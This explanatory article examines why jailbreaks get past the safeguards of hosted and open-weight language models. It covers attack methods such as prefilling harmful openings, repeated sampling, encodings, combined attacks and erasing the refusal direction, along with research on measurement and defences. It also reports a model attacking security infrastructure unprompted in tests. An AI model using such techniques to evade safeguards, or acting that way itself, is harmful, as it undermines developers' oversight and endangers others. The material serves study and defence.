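# Why jailbreaks persist in frontier language models, and how their disclosure affects open-weight releases

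## What is a jailbreak, and what is it meant to get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards and draws out help the developer meant it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code in reply to a request, called a prompt. Developers want models to refuse requests that range from writing malware to advising on biological weapons, and a safeguard is any measure they take against such misuse. There is no known way to prevent all jailbreaks, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to them.

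How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on where the model runs. People can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Much of the protection that companies describe in their announcements exists only for closed models.

### One request on its way through a hosted model

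Suppose someone asks a chatbot that runs on a company's servers to write working ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment.

The model's ability to answer comes mostly from pretraining, in which the developer has it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error. That text covers encryption, operating systems and software flaws, among much else, so a model that has become good at programming has also learned much of what is needed to write ransomware. After pretraining alone, a model has no particular habit of declining requests and continues whatever text it gets.

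Refusal training is the later part of training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The developer gives the model examples of such requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliance, and the weights shift until a refusal becomes the likely reply. This stops most people who ask plainly for ransomware. But the training changes the model's behaviour without necessarily removing the underlying knowledge.

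Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check the model's requests and answers and block harmful ones. They often check a request before the model receives it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI also uses classifiers that check the model's internal activity as well as its words, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

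The answer to the ransomware request can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI makes its model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Fable, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted and is available to organisations Anthropic has approved. This was still the arrangement for the versions released in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

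The last layer is monitoring, which happens after the conversation. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days so that staff can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread across many innocent-looking requests. Engineers call this combination of layers "defence in depth". Each layer misses some attacks, and the developer hopes that no attack gets past all of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and quickly shutting down any that succeed.

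Only the pretrained knowledge and the refusal training are in the weights. The classifiers, account controls and monitoring are software and staff on the developer's side, which is how Anthropic can sell one model with two sets of rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a mixed case, a refusal boundary in GPT-6 Astra that the company can tighten for risky users. Training made the model's boundary adjustable, but OpenAI's own systems decide whose requests get the stricter treatment.

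A person who downloads an open-weight model gets its knowledge and refusal training, but no classifiers around it. A company that hosts the model for customers can add them. Someone running it at home can leave them out, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. The definition in MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also covers that kind of change to the weights. "Jailbreak" more commonly refers to prompting alone, and the distinction is useful because a person who can change the weights doesn't need a prompt that gets past the refusal training.

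### What a jailbreak is not

Strict safeguards also block people who want nothing harmful. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in its first days and getting the weaker model instead. This is a false refusal, the opposite error to a jailbreak, and developers can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to catch requests it knew were probably benign, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless content. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin. Anthropic later defended the very broad biology filter by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

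Prompt injection is hard to separate from jailbreaking because sources define the terms differently. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in the kind of prompt injection that worries companies most, someone else plants hostile instructions in a web page, document or tool output, and the model follows them when it reads the material. Real Python, a site for programmers, calls this indirect injection. It uses "direct injection" for hostile instructions that come from the user, which is close to a jailbreak. OWASP, whose lists of software security risks are a standard reference, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so the same incident can be described by either name.

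A model can also do harm with no attacker present. OpenAI tested for this after AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a third party's systems. It gave models very hard tasks and, as bait, surrounding security infrastructure that they could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and the newer Astra never did. No one had prompted Sol to do this, so it was misalignment, a fault in the model's own behavior, and a better filter on users' requests would not have prevented it.

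Some techniques work but don't get past anything the developer was trying to protect. Anthropic does not count tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message, as jailbreaks, because it publishes those instructions itself. Other cases are less clear. Soon after Fable 5 launched, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle because the layers of protection can fail separately. A prompt may get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, while the classifiers still block everything Anthropic built them to block.

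### One bad answer, a narrow jailbreak and a universal one

A screenshot of a chatbot producing something harmful shows only that one request got one bad answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on frontier models, Xander Davies contrasts this with a universal jailbreak, a method that keeps producing accurate, harmful help through the many exchanges a serious project would take. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's protections on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories on the same model. These figures are old, from when GPT-5 was new, but the gap between them explains how a company can truthfully report strong protection in the few areas where it has invested while users post toxic output from the same model on the same day.

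Narrow jailbreaks unblock one specific behaviour, which places them between a stray answer and a universal jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes those that reach a behaviour harmful in itself from minor ones, which get only as far as the safety margin. In its example of a minor jailbreak, researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

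After learning of the Amazon report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5, and the model was offline for everyone from 12 June to 1 July 2026. This outcome did not depend on whether the finding was labelled a jailbreak. The industry had no agreed way to grade how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic and its partners began drafting one only afterwards.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, roughly the share of test attempts that draw a harmful answer. They apply the attack to a set of harmful requests, and a grader marks each answer as a success or a failure. The grader may be a person, a list of keywords or another AI model.

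The word "attempts" hides a choice. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, published rates generally count requests and not individual tries. With n requests and up to K tries at each,

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in K tries) ÷ n.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on K, the number of tries. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and about a 98% chance in 392, with no improvement to the attack itself.

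The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues. They reported that their attack, which exploits the randomness in a model's output, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method. But their method got 392 answers per request, while the rival got one. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, and sampled 50 answers to each under conditions that made the output varied. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The graders were not identical, so the two numbers aren't exactly comparable, but a sophisticated attack should beat repeated sampling by more than five percentage points.

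The choice of grader can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack exploits the fact that models get less safety training in less common languages. It scored 96.0% and ranked first of the eight under a keyword grader, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7% and ranked last under an AI grader that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of 50 answers merely translated the request back into English, and the keyword grader counted these translations as successes.

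Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two other attacks. A method that rewords the request scored 64% and one that uses fictional framing scored 32% under the first setup, but they scored 16% and 66% under the second.

Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the test of persistence, with 100 answers to each unaltered request. Llama 2 had refused all 50 requests when asked once. Over 100 answers, the keyword grader found at least one success on every request and the stricter AI grader on half of them, while an informal reading by hand gave roughly 42%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that refusal training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. A test of one small model on 50 requests is limited evidence for this, but it is a good reason to distrust any safety claim based on one try per request.

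A more careful grader still makes mistakes, and its error rates can differ between systems. If the true success rate is α, and the grader catches a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally unsafe systems, with α at 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. If T is 90% and F is 30% on the first system, its measured rate is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% on the second, its measured rate is 46%, so it looks safer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which checks six widely used graders against human labels, notes that they also encode different definitions of success.

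Some of the requests in these tests are not harmful. One widely cited set of 160 requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps. The set also has ten requests on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, two were clearly within the policy, and seven were borderline. A model that answers any of the ten is still marked as unsafe.

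Finally, a rate depends on which safeguards were switched on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that an outside partner got no harmful compliance from Fable 5 on single requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results don't show which model is harder to jailbreak, because OpenAI presents its figure as a gain in the model's own refusals, while Anthropic's partner tested a model with its safeguards around it, using different requests and attacks.

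Outsiders can't easily tell the layers apart either. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark it passed on every prompt, so any score would have been the weaker model's.

Jailbreaks are a real problem even though they are hard to measure. Anthropic and its outside partners spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the company still expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. The first question is why jailbreaks survive that much testing. The second is what happens when the weights are public and a person who gets past the refusal training faces no classifier, account check or monitoring.

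## Why does refusal training leave ways through?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. Refusal training shifts those probabilities towards a refusal. It gives no extra reward for removing the ability to write ransomware, because a model that can write it but refuses gets the same reward as one that can't. Removing the knowledge is a separate and harder task. Because the ability is still there after refusal training, a jailbreak only has to shift the probabilities back towards answering.

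Researchers have four main explanations for why a prompt can get past refusal training. They overlap, and some may describe the same weakness at different levels of detail.

### Helpfulness and fluency pull against refusal

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) pointed out in *Jailbroken* that an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Refusing such a prompt would mean ignoring an innocent-looking instruction or breaking off a text at an unnatural point. They called this failure competing objectives. The model was trained far more on continuing text than on refusing, so it sometimes complies.

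The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in the spring of 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from the models' developers' own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an attacker would. One attack used GPT-4's tendency to follow instructions about the style of its answer, and it drew harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it drew none. The attack therefore worked because of what the instructions asked for, rather than because extra text confused the model.

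Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model trained the same way should have the same problem. The training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards good answers but also penalises the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. Safety training therefore involves a tradeoff between refusal and pretrained behaviour, and adding size or data doesn't change that tradeoff. Wei and colleagues couldn't examine the internals of the models they tested, so this part of the account is based on how the models behaved and on published training methods.

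### Abilities that safety training never reached

Pretraining includes a huge range of languages, formats and contexts. Refusal training uses far fewer examples, and they are much more alike. The model can therefore understand kinds of requests that its refusal training never covered, and it may answer them instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation.

Their clearest case involves requests written in a text encoding that most people can't read at sight. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, couldn't read it either, and gave harmful answers to 3% of the encoded requests and unclear ones to 91%. GPT-4, the more capable model, had learned the encoding in pretraining, which made it more vulnerable, and it gave harmful answers to 34%.

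A gap in refusal training is useful to an attacker only if the model can do what the attacker asks. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked small models in less common languages, the models often failed to refuse but gave no real help. As models improve at these languages, more of these failures should give attackers real help.

Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it open to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. The model even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on Claude, and at least one worked on GPT-4. On 317 further requests that weren't used to design the attacks, the best three attacks between them succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These figures count any on-topic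 answer, accurate or not, so they overstate how much real help an attacker would have got.

The strongest single attack on GPT-4 combined several simple ones. It succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, while each of the simple attacks succeeded on well under half. This makes defense harder, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits the problem with newer tests. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the safety training.

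GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long obsolete, and the particular attacks matter less now than the prediction that each new ability gives safety training more to cover. Both explanations remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as prominent but says researchers still don't understand well enough why particular attacks succeed. They also deal with the aims and data of training, and don't explain what training does to the model.

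### A few tokens deep

Refusal training leaves ways through partly because it mostly changes how replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to small chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with a single stock phrase 96.7% of the time.

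They then tested the base versions of both models, which had been pretrained but had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the models continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who begin by saying they can't help seldom go on to help, and the models had learned this pattern from pretraining. A developer can thus make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin with a refusal.

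To see whether developers had in fact done this, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version along the whole length of harmful answers, token by token. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero where two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

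P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token).

Training can make harmful answers rare just by making the model unlikely to start one, and the model may remain as likely as before to continue one it has started. If something gets the model past the opening, training then does little to stop it. Llama 2 produced harmful content in almost no cases when asked plainly, but in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were.

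Ordinary safety training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example answers don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. When the model instead learns from rewards on its own answers, it soon starts every answer to a risky request with a refusal. It then almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes what it would have written there.

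Shallow training helps explain several attacks that look unrelated, since many of them make a compliant opening more likely. It also explains why sending the same prompt repeatedly works, because random sampling will eventually produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues tried to remove the cause by training Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The 42% to 57% success rates fell to between 3% and 5%, and the model lost little of its general usefulness. An attack that searches automatically for effective wording still succeeded more often than that against the retrained model, though its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Depth clearly matters, but something else was also letting that attack through.

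Newer training methods suppress unsafe text further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages and lowers the probability of unsafe text throughout the answer. Averaged over three models, the suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training.

A model may have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness get clearer as such an answer grows longer, even when the model keeps writing. These signs are far clearer at the markers that open the assistant's turn than in the words of the answer, and ordinary generation seems to make little use of them.

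### Where refusal sits inside the model

If a model can recognise that a text is harmful and still continue, then recognising harm and refusing must be at least partly separate. Researchers have looked for both in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space often corresponds to a recognisable feature, such as a topic or a tone.

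Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that seemed to control refusal. When they erased it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added it, models refused harmless requests too, including one that declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

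Erasing a model's refusal direction requires access to its weights, which open-weight models provide. But Arditi and colleagues also found that some automatically generated prompts interfere with the same direction, so a user without that access can get part of the same effect through prompts.

One direction turned out to be too simple. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a few basic directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another. Every mixture

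r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one above zero,

also controls refusal. The ban on negative amounts makes sure that each ingredient pushes towards refusing. All the models they tested had cones, of up to five dimensions.

Directions at right angles can still influence each other as a signal passes through the model's layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, in which two directions count as independent only if tampering with one leaves the other unaffected. Several directions passed, so a model has more than one mechanism for refusing, and an attack that disables one may leave others working. This helps defenders a little, although five dimensions out of thousands is still a small target.

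A single direction may still describe models' refusal behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks some ability, and finds a different direction for each. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that a shared core determines whether the model refuses, while smaller components shape how the refusal reads.

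*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. A successful jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed on. So at least some jailbreaks don't work the way people often describe, by tricking the model into thinking a request is innocent.

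*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer than any other study to observing competing objectives at work. It examines attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers' attack exploits the model's tendency to continue whatever text it has. They ran one version of each prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, then swapped activations between the two, one head at a time, to find which heads affected whether the model refused. In Llama 2, only a few did, mainly in the middle and later layers.

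Then they switched those heads off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects, as these success rates for Llama 2 show.

| Set of harmful requests | Model unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
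| AdvBench (520 requests) | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The safety heads did different jobs in the two models Deng and colleagues studied. With its safety heads turned off, Llama 2 identified only 51.5% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 89.0%. Qwen2.5 stayed at 97.1%, so its safety heads seem to produce the refusal rather than recognize the harm. A repair designed around one model's safety heads might not help another model.

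These results warrant caution because both models have only about 7 billion parameters, the study covers a single type of attack, and the answers ran to at most 32 tokens. That is long enough to see whether a model starts to comply, but too short to tell whether it would have given useful help. Nearly all research on how refusal works inside a model uses small open-weight models, because outsiders can't examine a closed model's activations. We can only make an educated guess about how much of it carries over to Fable or Astra.

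### What a refusal can hide

Testers normally see only one or a few of the answers a model could give. Two models can both refuse a request even though one was far closer to answering it.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, set out in October to measure that difference. Their quantity, harmful reachability, is the total probability of all the harmful ways in which an answer could go. For a request x and answers y that are L tokens long,

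H_L(x) = sum of P(y | x) over every y that a judge marks as harmful.

There are too many possible answers to add up, so the search kept at most the two most likely tokens at each step and looked eight tokens ahead. Another language model then judged the resulting continuations, of which there were at most 256 per request.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. When the models chose the most likely token at every step, none gave a harmful answer, so all four had an attack success rate of 0%. The second column below shows the probability the models still assigned to harmful answers. The third shows that probability under the most effective of 18 known jailbreak techniques for each request. The last shows the share of requests for which at least one technique produced a harmful answer when the researchers sampled actual answers.

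| Model | Reachability, plain request | Reachability, best of 18 techniques | Requests broken in sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Mistral scored perfectly on the ordinary test despite having a one-in-five chance of heading towards harm. But under attack it did somewhat better than the Qwen models, which had looked fifty times safer. How firmly a model refuses plain requests is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks.

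The last column shows the opposite problem. The sampling test drew 100 answers per technique for each of 30 requests, or 1,800 answers per request. With that many tries, three of the four models fail on every request, so the results don't distinguish those three.

Across 540 pairings of request and technique, reachability correlated with the measured success rate, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model (1 would be perfect agreement). The method's main weakness is that it covers only the first eight tokens of an answer, and an answer that begins compliantly can still turn out harmless or useless. It may also miss harmful answers on the unlikely branches it cuts off. Even so, it directly supports the suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that refusal training makes harmful answers rare but not impossible.

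### What a thousand tries can do

Even if a model rarely gives harmful answers, an attacker who can try enough times will probably get one. If each try has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, a tester who asks ten times will almost certainly see ten refusals, but an attacker has about a 63% chance of success with 1,000 tries and about a 99% chance with 4,600. If the developer then makes harmful answers ten times rarer, the attacker needs 10,000 tries to get back to 63%. Better refusal training of this kind increases the number of tries needed in proportion, which helps most where each try costs money or might get an account banned.

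The formula assumes that tries are independent and all have the same chance of success. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models what happens when this is false. In the model, an attacker makes many random variations of a request and samples one or more answers to each. The chance of success depends on both the request and the variation, so answers to the same variation tend to succeed or fail together, and repeating a variation brings diminishing returns.

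The simple formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose half of all harmful requests succeed on 0.2% of tries and the other half never do. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries at each request the attacker has broken about 43% of them, rather than the 63% the formula gives, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. Whenever requests differ like this, using the average rate in the formula overstates the attacker's success.

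Real differences between requests are large, at least in some models. Biroli's fitted spread for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model implies that a fairly easy request (one standard deviation from the mean) is about 34 times as likely to succeed on a given try as a fairly hard one. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the ratio is only about 3.

The statistical model describes each of five small language models with five numbers. It was fitted to attacks with at most 100 variations, then used to predict how many requests would still have no successful attack after up to 10,000. For the two Qwen chat models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier method. A developer could use this to estimate the effect of a long attack from a short test.

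The absolute success rates are less reliable. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, they agreed with only 14% of the main AI judge's verdicts of harm, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The predictions also held under the stricter labels, but with those labels as many as 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. That is a reason to doubt that every request would eventually succeed with enough attempts, as the formula might suggest. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a user of a closed model can't do, although a check that changed the written characters instead fitted the same pattern.

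Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first. Biroli leaves such attacks out of the model, even though this is how skilled jailbreakers work.

### How far better training can go

Refusal training is still improving. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more of the requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and academic groups have made sharp improvements on smaller models.

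Deng and colleagues used their attention heads to build a defence. They steered each model by strengthening its safety heads and counteracting its continuation heads, then trained an ordinary copy to imitate the result. They tested the defence on two sets of requests kept out of training. The attack's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 26% to 9% on one set and from 58% to 12% on the other. On Qwen2.5 it fell from 36% to 8% and from 68% to 5%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge didn't drop. Plain fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, protected Llama 2 about as well, but both models lost some general ability.

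Consistency training targets mismatched generalisation more directly by teaching a model to answer a disguised harmful request as it would the plain one. Earlier versions collected refusals to plain requests in advance, then trained the model to give the same refusals to the disguised requests. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) suspected that models trained this way mostly memorise the examples.

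In their version the model writes its own answer to the disguised request at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that answer token by token. For each token y_t the training signal is

δ_t = log P_model(y_t | disguised request, answer so far) − log P_copy(y_t | plain request, answer so far).

If the model starts to comply where the copy would have refused, the copy gives those tokens a very low probability, so δ_t is large and training makes them less likely. This corrects mistakes the model actually makes, without anyone having to write example refusals.

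Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 32%, 38% and 36% of the time before training, and 0%, 0% and 1% afterwards. The older kind of consistency training did nearly as well on this test, with 0%, 4% and 0%.

The two methods performed differently in a harder test, in which the researchers trained another language model to attack each defended model specifically, rewarding it whenever it got harmful answers. This attacker succeeded on 97% of requests on average when the models had no added defence. With the older method in place, it succeeded on about 12% of requests on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% with the new method. On gpt-oss-20b the two methods were about equally secure, but the older one made the model refuse many more harmless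 requests and reduced its scores on three tests of general ability to single digits.

These impressive results count against the view that jailbreaks of this sort are inherent in how developers train models, but they leave a lot open. The method can only spread refusals that the model already gives, so if the frozen copy answers the plain request, the model being trained learns no refusal from it. The copy's own safety training may also affect only the first few tokens of an answer, in which case its corrections would be strong at the start and weak later on. Finally, zero successful jailbreaks in 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

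The biggest uncertainty is whether the results hold for other kinds of disguise. The training jailbreaks and the fixed test set both came from one family of attack, which rewrites a request in a more acceptable setting. The trained attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of practice. A developer can't predict from good results on these tests what will happen with an unfamiliar language, a long conversation or an ability that the next model turns out to have.

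## How much do classifiers and monitoring help?

Companies that host their models add classifiers and monitoring to catch what gets past refusal training. These layers have made the best-protected models much harder to jailbreak, though skilled attackers still succeed. Some leading models remain easy to jailbreak.

### How a classifier learns what to block

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic introduced a method for training classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules describe content the classifier should block and similar content it should allow. A language model turns the rules into many example requests and answers, and the developer trains the classifier on them. Adding plenty of harmless text to the training data reduces false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting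 to collect real attacks.

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the second could stop an answer while the model was still writing it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some exchanges look harmless when someone reads only the request or only the answer, but are clearly harmful when the two are read together. Attacks that exploit this weakness tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, but scored 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces the model's capability even less.

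Anthropic's newer classifiers read the answer in the context of the request. The first version cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the final design has two stages. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations, scores every exchange. It costs almost nothing because the model has to compute those activations anyway. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough to go on to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

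z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If z is too high, the system blocks the exchange. The probe and the larger classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The whole system uses 3.5% of the computing power that the old pair used.

### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. With a lower threshold, the system blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

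Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do in authorised tests. It wants them to allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic isn't very concerned about these requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them so that the classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones.

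The margin was much wider in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so it couldn't answer "What is protein?" A narrower filter is hard to write because harmful and useful biology overlap. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that in its tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was therefore willing, on closer examination, to let Fable answer most of the requests the original classifier had blocked.

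The remaining restrictions affect biologists. Fable 5 still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules can distinguish a question about a blood test from one about a weapon, but they can't distinguish between people who ask the same question for different reasons. Anthropic therefore plans to give researchers access through a separate programme that considers who they are.

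The change's effect on safety is harder to judge. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research, but that description is much less precise than the 85% figure for the benefit.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about one in 500 blocked requests will be harmful.

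More generally, if a share r of all requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly blocks a share w of the rest, then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = rc ÷ (rc + (1 − r)w).

When harmful requests are a tiny share of all requests (r), the share of blocked requests that are harmful depends mostly on how often the classifier blocks harmless ones (w). Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 99 would hardly change that share. Reducing w from 0.5% to 0.05% would cut the number of wrongly blocked requests to about 5,000, and about one blocked request in 50 would be harmful.

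Anthropic's newer system operates at around that lower level. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original system. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said only that its classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, but Anthropic was evidently willing to accept far more false alarms for a more dangerous model.

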